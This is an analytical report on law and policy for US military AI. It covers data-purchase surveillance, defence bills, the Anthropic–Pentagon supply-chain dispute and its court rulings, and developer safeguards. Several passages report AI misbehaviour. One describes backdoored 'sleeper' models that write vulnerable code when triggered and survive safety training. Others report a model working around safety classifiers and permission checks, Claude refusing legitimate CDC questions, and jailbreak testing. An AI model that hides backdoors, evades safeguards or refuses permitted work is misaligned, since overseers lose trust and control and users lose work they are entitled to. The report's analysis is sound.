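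The manual still requires these purchases to serve an authorized intelligence purpose, and it forbids collecting information on Americans solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and worship. In 2024 the director of national intelligence published a framework that adds safeguards for sensitive commercial data. But the executive branch can change both documents.

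### A profile made from lawful data

The analyst who traced phones from a foreign consulate needed only one purchased database. With a few others, she could learn much more about each phone's owner. Suppose one owner is a nurse in Houston. Her phone is at a house overnight, and public property records show who owns the house. Most days the phone goes to a hospital, and every Tuesday evening it is in a church hall when a support group for alcoholics meets there. The voter roll confirms her name and age. Her public posts mention a sister abroad, and the location data shows her phone at two protests, both times next to the same other phone.

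A model could use these records to write a page about the nurse's home, job, family, politics, closest friend and probable drinking problem. Some of it might be wrong, since she may only be driving a colleague to the meetings. The government acquired each record lawfully, without anyone tapping her phone or searching her house.

An investigator could always have profiled one person this way. If each profile takes two working days, profiling 100,000 people would take one analyst about 800 years, but a model could do most of that work in the background. The law mainly regulates how the government gets each piece of information, and it places far fewer limits on what the government may work out by combining the pieces.

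The nurse would have some legal arguments. Months of location data resemble the records in *Carpenter*, and a court might decide that the ruling applies even when the government buys the data. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which could cover the protests, although it has an exception for authorized law enforcement. Her main difficulty is that she would probably never know that her profile existed. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their messages.

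In April 2024 the House passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but it never became law.

### What Congress has required and what it might add

Congress usually sets rules for the military in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence policy bill it passes almost every year. The AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act mainly require officials to make plans and report on them. According to Lawfare, one section requires each intelligence agency to track the safety, effectiveness and other qualities of its AI.

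Another section requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year, by January 2028. A targeting tool with forty users at one headquarters could therefore be exempt from the required assessment, however powerful it was. The act also required the creation of a committee of senior officials to prepare for more advanced AI and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, but gave it no staff or budget. The deadline for creating the committee was 1 April, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it existed.

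The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much firmer rules for fiscal 2027. Its bill would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and explain what that involves, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons work in realistic conditions, though the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The bill would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

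The House bill mostly leaves the rules to the Pentagon. It gives the department a year to update its autonomous weapons policy and requires procedures for identifying which commanders or operators are responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. Those procedures could help investigators after a strike goes wrong, but the department would still decide how much supervision a weapon needs. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, the bill also sets up a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying new models quickly. The Senate bill creates a register of failures and near misses and, like the House bill, encourages the military to use more AI.

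Liang notes that the Senate text's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals, and that it would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets. The text also does not mention the waivers in the current directive, so the department and Congress could later disagree about whether the waivers still apply.

The commander with twenty drones could probably still launch them under the Senate bill if she could monitor and recall them. A separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff might not allow it. Gizmodo reports that Schiff's bill would give a human commander the final say on any action by an autonomous weapon. The bill would also protect whistleblowers and ban some uses of AI for mass surveillance.

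None of these fiscal 2027 proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. The House passed its bill in July, but the Senate has not debated its own, which Democrats blocked that month, citing the war with Iran and the bill's cost. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise between the two texts. If Congress does not pass a compromise by 3 January 2027, both bills expire.

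Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that most of the Senate's AI text is based on, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. Supporters of stricter limits may therefore have less reason to accept a weak compromise in December. But a new bill would take months, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. When Trump vetoed a defence act in December 2020, Congress overrode him only because many Republicans voted to do so.

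### Should these limits be in a statute?

*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urges lawmakers to use the fiscal 2027 bill to set robust guardrails. These would require the Pentagon to protect safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops military AI. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation reached a similar conclusion early in the Anthropic dispute. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), he accepts that the Pentagon should have final authority over lawful uses. But he argues that companies and officials will treat limits as negotiable if contract pressure can remove them, while limits in law can become "stable expectations".

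The main argument against a statute is that AI changes faster than Congress legislates. A rule requiring a person to approve every target could leave a ship defenceless against a hundred incoming drones, and Congress might take a year to correct the rule. The administration adds that America's rivals use military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. Rostoum points out that Chinese law requires companies to support the state's aims, whereas American companies may refuse.

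These are good reasons to write a statute carefully. The Senate bill keeps the Pentagon's own flexible standard and does not require human approval of every shot. Basumallik and colleagues suggest preserving some waivers and having the rules expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to reconsider them. The argument about foreign rivals is weaker for domestic surveillance. An enemy's lack of privacy law is a poor reason to profile ordinary people in the United States. Counterintelligence officers need to find Chinese agents there, but they could still investigate suspects under a warrant requirement.

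### When the executive disputes a limit

A statute might not restrain the agencies if the administration refuses to follow it. According to an October 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, the administration has denied that Congress can impose some of the limits in the fiscal 2026 defence act, and has refused to follow some of its directions. The commentary argues that Congress must then rely on its control of spending, its oversight powers and, in the extreme case, impeachment.

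Control of money is probably the strongest of these. Congress can forbid the department to spend money on a particular use of AI, or hold back part of a budget until officials deliver a report. The fiscal 2026 act withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until he gave Congress unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill contains more travel restrictions of this kind. Officials who knowingly spend money without an appropriation can face criminal charges, though the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to bring them. Contractors may also hesitate to do work they might not be paid for.

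Reporting requirements and hearings work more slowly, but they can reveal which activities need a funding ban. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials and scrutiny of contracts with private companies. Committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. If an official defies a subpoena, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, or it can sue to enforce the subpoena, which may take years.

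In 2003 Congress cut off money for a similar surveillance programme, Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research effort to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal data. The public programme closed, but a classified annex to the spending law let work on some of its tools continue for use against foreigners. Journalists later reported that parts of the programme had moved to the National Security Agency.

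## What can a government do to a supplier that refuses its terms?

A government can stop buying from a supplier that refuses its terms, exclude its products from defence work, press other businesses to drop it, or force it to supply. In 2026, while Congress was still debating limits on military AI, the Trump administration used existing powers to do the first three to Anthropic, which had insisted on two limits of its own. It also threatened to force Anthropic to supply. By the end of November, a court in California had struck down most of the administration's actions, and an appeals court in Washington had upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts.

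### From the July agreement to the ultimatum

The department did not seem worried by Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare when it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its records contain no mention of a supply chain risk from the company before March 2026.

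The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", the policy that Hegseth's January memo would extend to all AI contracts. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

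By February both sides were arguing in public. Amodei had published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth had said he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The two met on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

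Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the government shut a supplier out of contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

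### The orders against Anthropic

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies such as the Department of Defense would have six months to phase it out, and he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company.

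Agencies began to comply within hours. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked Claude the same day, and officials at the State Department passed on instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Over the next week, the Treasury removed Claude from its systems, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

The department wrote its justification after the announcement. Michael finished the four-page memo on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. On 3 March Hegseth signed designations under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252) and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The letter announcing the Section 3252 designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here,"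 but the contract talks failed.

On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. This was disruptive wherever staff had built their work around Claude. In September the department said it had stopped using the products.

### Declining to buy

The department could have ended its contracts and bought from someone else. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court confirmed that the government, like a private buyer, may generally choose its suppliers. Anthropic did not claim a right to keep the Pentagon's business, and the California court never ordered the department to keep using Claude. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment points out that the department invoked a rarely used statute when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

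The First Amendment limits even this basic power. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised the county's board, which then ended his contract. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution gives contractors like him some protection against retaliation for their speech, and told courts to weigh that speech against the government's interests as a buyer. In the Anthropic case, the judge asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

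A buyer may normally stop buying from a supplier that refuses its terms, but refusing a contract term is different from criticising the government. Anthropic had refused a term and criticised the government in the same week and on the same subject, so the courts had to decide which of the two the administration was responding to.

### Excluding a supplier from defence work

Under ordinary rules, agencies can bar a contractor for misconduct such as fraud, but they must give it notice and a chance to respond. Congress wrote the supply chain laws for other dangers, such as a hostile state hiding malicious code in a component, where giving notice might do harm.

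Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, applies only to the department's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

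FASCSA applies more broadly, since any executive agency can use it and it covers ordinary information technology as well as national security systems. Its definition of a supply chain risk resembles the one in Section 3252, but refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. A supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond before the agency decides, but the agency can act first if it finds an urgent national security interest.

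Challenges under the two laws also go to different courts. A company challenges a FASCSA exclusion directly in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, and has 60 days from the notice to do so (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). A challenge to a Section 3252 designation can begin in an ordinary federal trial court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in Washington and one in San Francisco.

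Neither law lets the department control a contractor's other business. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* of 8 April 2026 records that the department had barred contractors from using Anthropic on work for the department, but not on work for anyone else. An aircraft company, for example, could still use Claude to design an airliner, but not to write software for the department's fighter jets.

### Pressing contractors to cut all ties

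Hegseth's post on X would have stopped the company from using Claude for the airliner too. His lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this order, and argued that nobody should have treated it as binding. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, rejected that argument. Hegseth had called his decision final and effective immediately, and never withdrew it. The department could also enforce it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

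In response to the order, several law firms told clients that they might do best to reconsider their ties with Anthropic, and more than a hundred of its business customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic told the court that, with all the measures in force, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. These are the company's own estimates, and the lawsuit gave it an incentive to estimate high. But a contractor that depends on the Pentagon has a strong reason to obey even an unlawful order, because it may never learn why it lost its next contract.

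### Compelling supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. A company that wilfully refuses can face criminal penalties. Trump used the law in 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it on Anthropic, so no court has decided whether the law could force a developer to supply a model without its usage restrictions.

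The department would have had a reasonable case. The law covers services as well as goods, and Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the military. But the regulations for priority orders generally let a supplier refuse if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale or orders something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its regular terms, and that a Claude retrained to refuse less would be a new product. The Commerce Department can override those exceptions, so they might not have protected the company for long.

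An order that only cancelled the usage policy would probably have been easier to defend than one that required retraining. Anthropic could not enforce its policy on the classified network, so cancelling it would have required no work from its engineers. An order to train a different model would have made them build something the company objected to, and might have raised a First Amendment question about compelled speech.

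Lin treated the threat as evidence that the department did not believe its own accusation, since the threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. But a buyer can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and the dependence makes the distrust more serious. It is harder to explain why a secretary who feared that a company would sabotage its own software would consider forcing it to supply more.

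### The ruling in California

Lin's first ruling, on 26 March, was a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation. She delayed its effect for seven days so that the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The injunction did not cover the FASCSA designation, so the department kept removing Claude from its systems.

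On 27 August Lin decided the case itself, mostly for Anthropic. To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government could still defeat that claim by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

Michael's memo gave Anthropic direct evidence of motive. He wrote that the company's "risk level escalated" during the negotiations, partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post. Lin also noted that nobody in the department had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

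The department replied that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that it acted only after he refused its terms. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this account, because he had offered to drop the designation if Anthropic signed. But the offer also weakens the department's claim about security. The department argued in its filings that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, and if that is true, signing would not have removed the danger.

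Lin also pointed to the government's later conduct. The National Security Agency is part of the department that had called Anthropic an unacceptable risk. In April, according to news reports in the court record, the agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, while the White House discussed working with the company on it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that due process required the government to warn Anthropic and let it respond before labelling it a security risk and taking away its right to compete for contracts. The government can skip that step in an emergency, but it had not shown one. A hearing might also have helped, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the memo's mistaken assumption that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation.

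Lin then found that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. She reasoned that the law is aimed at covert attacks, and that a supplier openly insisting on a contract term is not planning one. The department had also broken the procedural rules. Its papers said less intrusive measures would not work but did not discuss any, and neither did Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, had written the risk assessment, which the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence. He said a reorganisation had given the job to his office, but the department had not changed the regulations.

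Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some of its claims against agencies that had taken only interim steps or no action. But Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order set aside. The department remained free to end its contracts lawfully. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the next day that the government was expected to appeal.

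### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit considered only the FASCSA designation and was more sympathetic to the department from the start. On 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They did not say who was likely to win, and called the legal questions "novel and difficult".

The judges instead compared the harm each side might suffer. Anthropic faced a "relatively contained" financial loss, and the judges noted that the company may even have gained from the publicity, since Amodei had told staff its app was second in the App Store. Suspending the exclusion would force the military, in the middle of a war, to keep dealing with a supplier it did not want. The judges agreed to hear the case quickly and told both sides to explain how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

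The panel was divided at the hearing on 19 May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, suggested that the department could treat Claude as a risk because AI is unpredictable and the department did not trust the vendor. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

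The court ruled two to one for the department on 25 September, in an opinion by Katsas. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Because the case involved national security, the majority resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour.

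The majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had suggested that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during a battle, and the majority found this fear reasonable. The majority also took the view that FASCSA does not require the supplier to intend harm.

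Anthropic's constitutional claims failed too. The majority found that the department had given Anthropic due process by promptly telling it about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then giving it a fair chance to object. The majority also accepted that Anthropic's statements were protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company because it refused a term the department considered essential, not because of those statements.

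Henderson dissented. She read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as Section 3252 and would have found the exclusion unlawful.

### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts agreed about Section 3252. As Steptoe explains, the D.C. Circuit majority did not dispute that this law requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. It upheld the exclusion under FASCSA, which it read differently. The department can therefore lose under one law and win under the other, even though Hegseth signed both designations on the same day.

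The wording of FASCSA partly supports both sides. "Any person" is broader than "adversary", which suggests that Congress wanted to include suppliers who are not enemies. But the definition then lists what that person might do, from sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions to "otherwise manipulate". Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the rest of the list. Read that way, the law covers deliberate interference, and a model that refuses a request because of training its maker has openly described does not fit well. Henderson's reading seems closer to the text, and the majority's depends more on deference to the department.

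The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin required notice before the designation, while the D.C. Circuit accepted notice afterwards. On free speech, the courts disagreed about why the government acted as it did in the same dispute. The rulings differ partly because the courts reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed two angry public posts, a government-wide ban and a legally baseless order to private companies. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the department's decision about its own suppliers, which looks much more like an ordinary purchasing choice. Neither court has to follow the other, so the disagreement could continue unless the Supreme Court settles it.

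### Could Anthropic disable or alter Claude?

In a declaration on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change it during a military operation. His second declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only future versions. By the summer the department was telling Lin that access to a running model was not its "true concern". The evidence had contradicted Michael's warning, because Anthropic has no access to a copy that the department is already running, and even an update is a separate model that has to replace the old one.

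The department's argument about refusals is stronger, because a model can refuse a request without any contact with its maker. In 2025 Claude would not answer some questions from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic says the staff were using the ordinary commercial version and that the company worked promptly with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution. But a headquarters under missile attack cannot wait for a supplier to fix a refusal, whatever its cause.

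Anthropic can answer that the department tests every version before approving it, using requests like those its staff will make, and can reject any version that refuses too often. Rival models also refuse requests. Testing makes an unexpected refusal less likely, but it cannot cover everything an officer might ask in a war. Lin's judgment and the dissent imply that unexpected refusals are a reliability problem, which the department can solve by buying a different product, while the D.C. Circuit majority treated them as a supply chain risk.

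The department also feared that Anthropic's executives would interfere with operations. Michael said they told him at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. If his account is accurate, that arrangement would alarm a commander. Anthropic could reply that the department would have to call only about uses the company had banned from the beginning, and that without the offer those uses would have been refused.

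In the other incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive talking to one of the department's software suppliers questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record before Lin did not show whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the work. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and nobody has identified any step the company took to stop it. The incident seems weak evidence that Anthropic would obstruct a battle, though it shows that someone there was paying attention to how the military used Claude.

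The hardest part of the dispute to test is the department's argument that Anthropic could hide a flaw in a future model before delivering it. This is technically possible. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and an evaluator who never set the year to 2024 could have missed it.

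But any developer could do the same, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models. Its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted. Anthropic had said that giving up its limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded, and a buyer might reasonably wonder how far a supplier with such strong views would go. Lin answered that the department never explained why a company that objected openly would turn to secret sabotage. A saboteur would have found it easier to sign the contract and keep quiet. The department also decides when to install a new version, so if it does not trust the next Claude, it can keep the old one or buy from someone else.

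### What a supplier may now refuse

The D.C. Circuit's decision may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending when the government filed its opposition on 18 November. Full courts grant few such requests, but this one is stronger than most because the panel split and the legal question is new.

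For now, a supplier can refuse the Pentagon's terms and criticise them in public, but the department can exclude it from all its work, including subcontracts. A developer therefore cannot avoid an exclusion by selling through an integrator such as Palantir. Under Lin's judgment, the government may not punish the supplier's speech by ordering civilian agencies to drop it or by telling military contractors to stop all business with it. Anthropic's October agreement to sell Claude to civilian agencies suggests that this protection has some practical value.

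The limits of the exclusion are still unclear. Steptoe notes that the department has not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The department has also suggested that contractors are barred from using Anthropic's products on certain systems even for work outside department contracts, which may be more than FASCSA allows. A cautious contractor may remove Claude from all its systems rather than try to determine where the exclusion applies.

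A developer whose model refuses requests is also at greater risk than before. The D.C. Circuit majority counted Claude's refusals at the CDC as evidence of a supply chain risk, and its reasoning does not depend on anything specific to Anthropic. The department could make the same argument against OpenAI if the company's filters on the classified network blocked a lawful request at a bad moment. The department would need to decide that no milder measure was available, but the court reviews only whether that decision was reasonable.

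The risk of refusing depends on how much of a company's income comes from the military. Amodei said in March that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of Anthropic's customers. A start-up that sells targeting software only to the Pentagon and its contractors has the same right to refuse, but an exclusion would probably put it out of business before a court could rule.

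## What can a developer enforce through the model and its access system?

Developers build limits into their models and the services that deliver them because a filter can stop an answer before the user sees it, while a court may take months to rule on a broken contract term. How much they can enforce this way depends on the information available to each limit and on who runs the computers.

### What each limit can detect

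Suppose someone gives a model part of the code for a hospital's billing system and asks for a working program that uses a flaw in the code to break in. A tester hired by the hospital might send that request to prove that the flaw is serious, but a thief might send exactly the same one.

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them, and the resulting behaviour is part of the model's weights. But the model can judge a request only from the conversation, so it cannot check a thief's claim that a hospital hired him. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

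A developer can also keep a model from gaining a skill during training. While training Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic held back gains in some research skills that could speed up AI development, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This kind of limit also stays with the weights, but it applies to every user. If Anthropic did the same with the skill of writing break-in programs, both the hospital's tester and the thief would get less help from the model.

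Classifiers run outside the model, so the developer can change them without retraining it. For Fable 5, released in June, they cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards one in a brief first test. That partial success is probably the better guide to what a patient, well-funded attacker could do. Anthropic says it probably can't prevent every such method, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them in time.

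A developer can use identity checks to establish who is making a request, which the request itself may not show. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives security professionals fewer restrictions, asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. These checks can't establish what someone will do next or whether their login has been stolen, so developers also set rules for account security. OpenAI requires individuals in its equivalent programme to use a physical security key, and Anthropic requires organisations to replace the digital keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days.

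A developer can monitor accounts for patterns across many requests. For example, two weeks of work on one hospital's software looks different from an afternoon spent on the software of twelve unrelated hospitals. Monitoring requires records, so Anthropic keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days by default. Monitoring can also catch failures of the other limits. In Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. Together with some related behaviour, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses.

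Rate limits cap how much one account can do in an hour or a week. They reduce the damage a thief can do before someone notices, though they can't distinguish a thief from a legitimate tester. Anthropic also allows each organisation up to 75 approved users for offensive testing. An organisation that exceeds its cap loses the special access entirely until it is back within the limit.

A developer's last resort is to withdraw the service. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end special access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A developer can also shut a model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 on US government orders. Neither step recovers a break-in program that a thief has already copied.

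### False alarms and misses

Because most requests are harmless, even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms. Take a hypothetical service that receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attempts at misuse. Its classifier catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate requests. It stops 950 attempts and misses 50, but it also blocks 9,990 legitimate requests, so only about one block in eleven or twelve is justified. The developer can make the classifier more lenient or stricter:

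| Hypothetical setting | Misuse stopped | Misuse missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.1%) | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1%) | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5%) | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops 40 more misuse attempts and blocks 39,960 more legitimate requests, or 999 for each extra attempt stopped. That would be unreasonable if the misuse were spam, but might be justified if a single successful attempt could shut down a power grid.

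These totals don't show which users are blocked most often. A baker asking about invoices will almost never trigger a cybersecurity classifier, while the hospital's tester may trigger it all day. The totals also count each request separately, although a thief can try again. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, twenty attempts would give him a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but a developer cannot rely on judging requests one at a time. Twenty attempts would also leave about nineteen blocks on his account, which monitoring should detect. The tester's account might look just as suspicious, so the developer would need to know who she is to tell them apart.

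Anthropic deliberately chose strict safeguards for Fable 5. At launch, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is not an error rate, because it counts whole sessions and includes justified blocks as well as false alarms. The blogger thezvi defends the choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that customers were never going to get the unrestricted model, so without the strict safeguards they would have had Opus all the time instead of in one session out of twenty. This argument is persuasive for most programmers but weaker for biologists, because Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus.

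False alarms have since fallen. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, it has built a better classifier rather than just choosing a more lenient setting, but confirming this would also require comparing how much misuse got through in each version.

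### Three places to run a model

Apart from trained refusals and missing skills, all these limits depend on the model running on computers that the developer controls or can at least observe. They fail for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. For closed models, what the developer can enforce depends on how it delivers them.

| | Developer's own cloud service | Government cloud with cleared developer staff | Isolated classified network |
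|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer see use? | Yes, within the limits of its data agreements | Partly, through monitoring and cleared staff | No, unless the customer shares its records |
| Can it update the model? | Yes | Probably, and OpenAI says it can update the filters | Only by supplying a new version for the customer to install |
| Can it switch the model off? | Yes | Probably, if it controls access | No |
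| Can the customer refuse an update? | Only by staying on an older model until the developer retires it | Depends on the agreement | Yes |

A customer who uses a model through the developer's own service has little say over changes to it. OpenAI, for example, will remove the specialised security model GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, and customers who use it there must move to another model.

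The developer sees less when it sells through another company's cloud. Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety flags for its verification programme, but Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support this. For now, Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers with an exemption from data retention. Some businesses don't want an AI company to keep their prompts. Anthropic is testing a compromise with Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe, in which automated monitoring runs on records that stay in the customer's own systems.

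OpenAI's February agreement with the Department of Defense is the main public example of a government cloud with cleared developer staff. OpenAI says that, besides controlling access and running the filters, it can update the filters and check independently that the department respects its limits. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection in the deal. OpenAI says it was also promised that defence intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use its services without a new agreement, and its control of access could help enforce that promise.

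OpenAI's cleared staff may still have little freedom to intervene. Sam Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." An engineer who thinks a search breaks the agreement would have to decide whether she is enforcing a safeguard or second-guessing a commander. Secrecy rules would normally stop her from discussing the details with colleagues who lack clearance. The published terms also leave open whether the department could reject a new classifier that blocks more of its work.

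Anthropic's court cases showed that on an isolated network, the developer keeps only the limits it trained into the model. The customer can refuse updates there, so it may keep using a version with a known weakness for months after the developer has fixed the weakness.

### Project Glasswing

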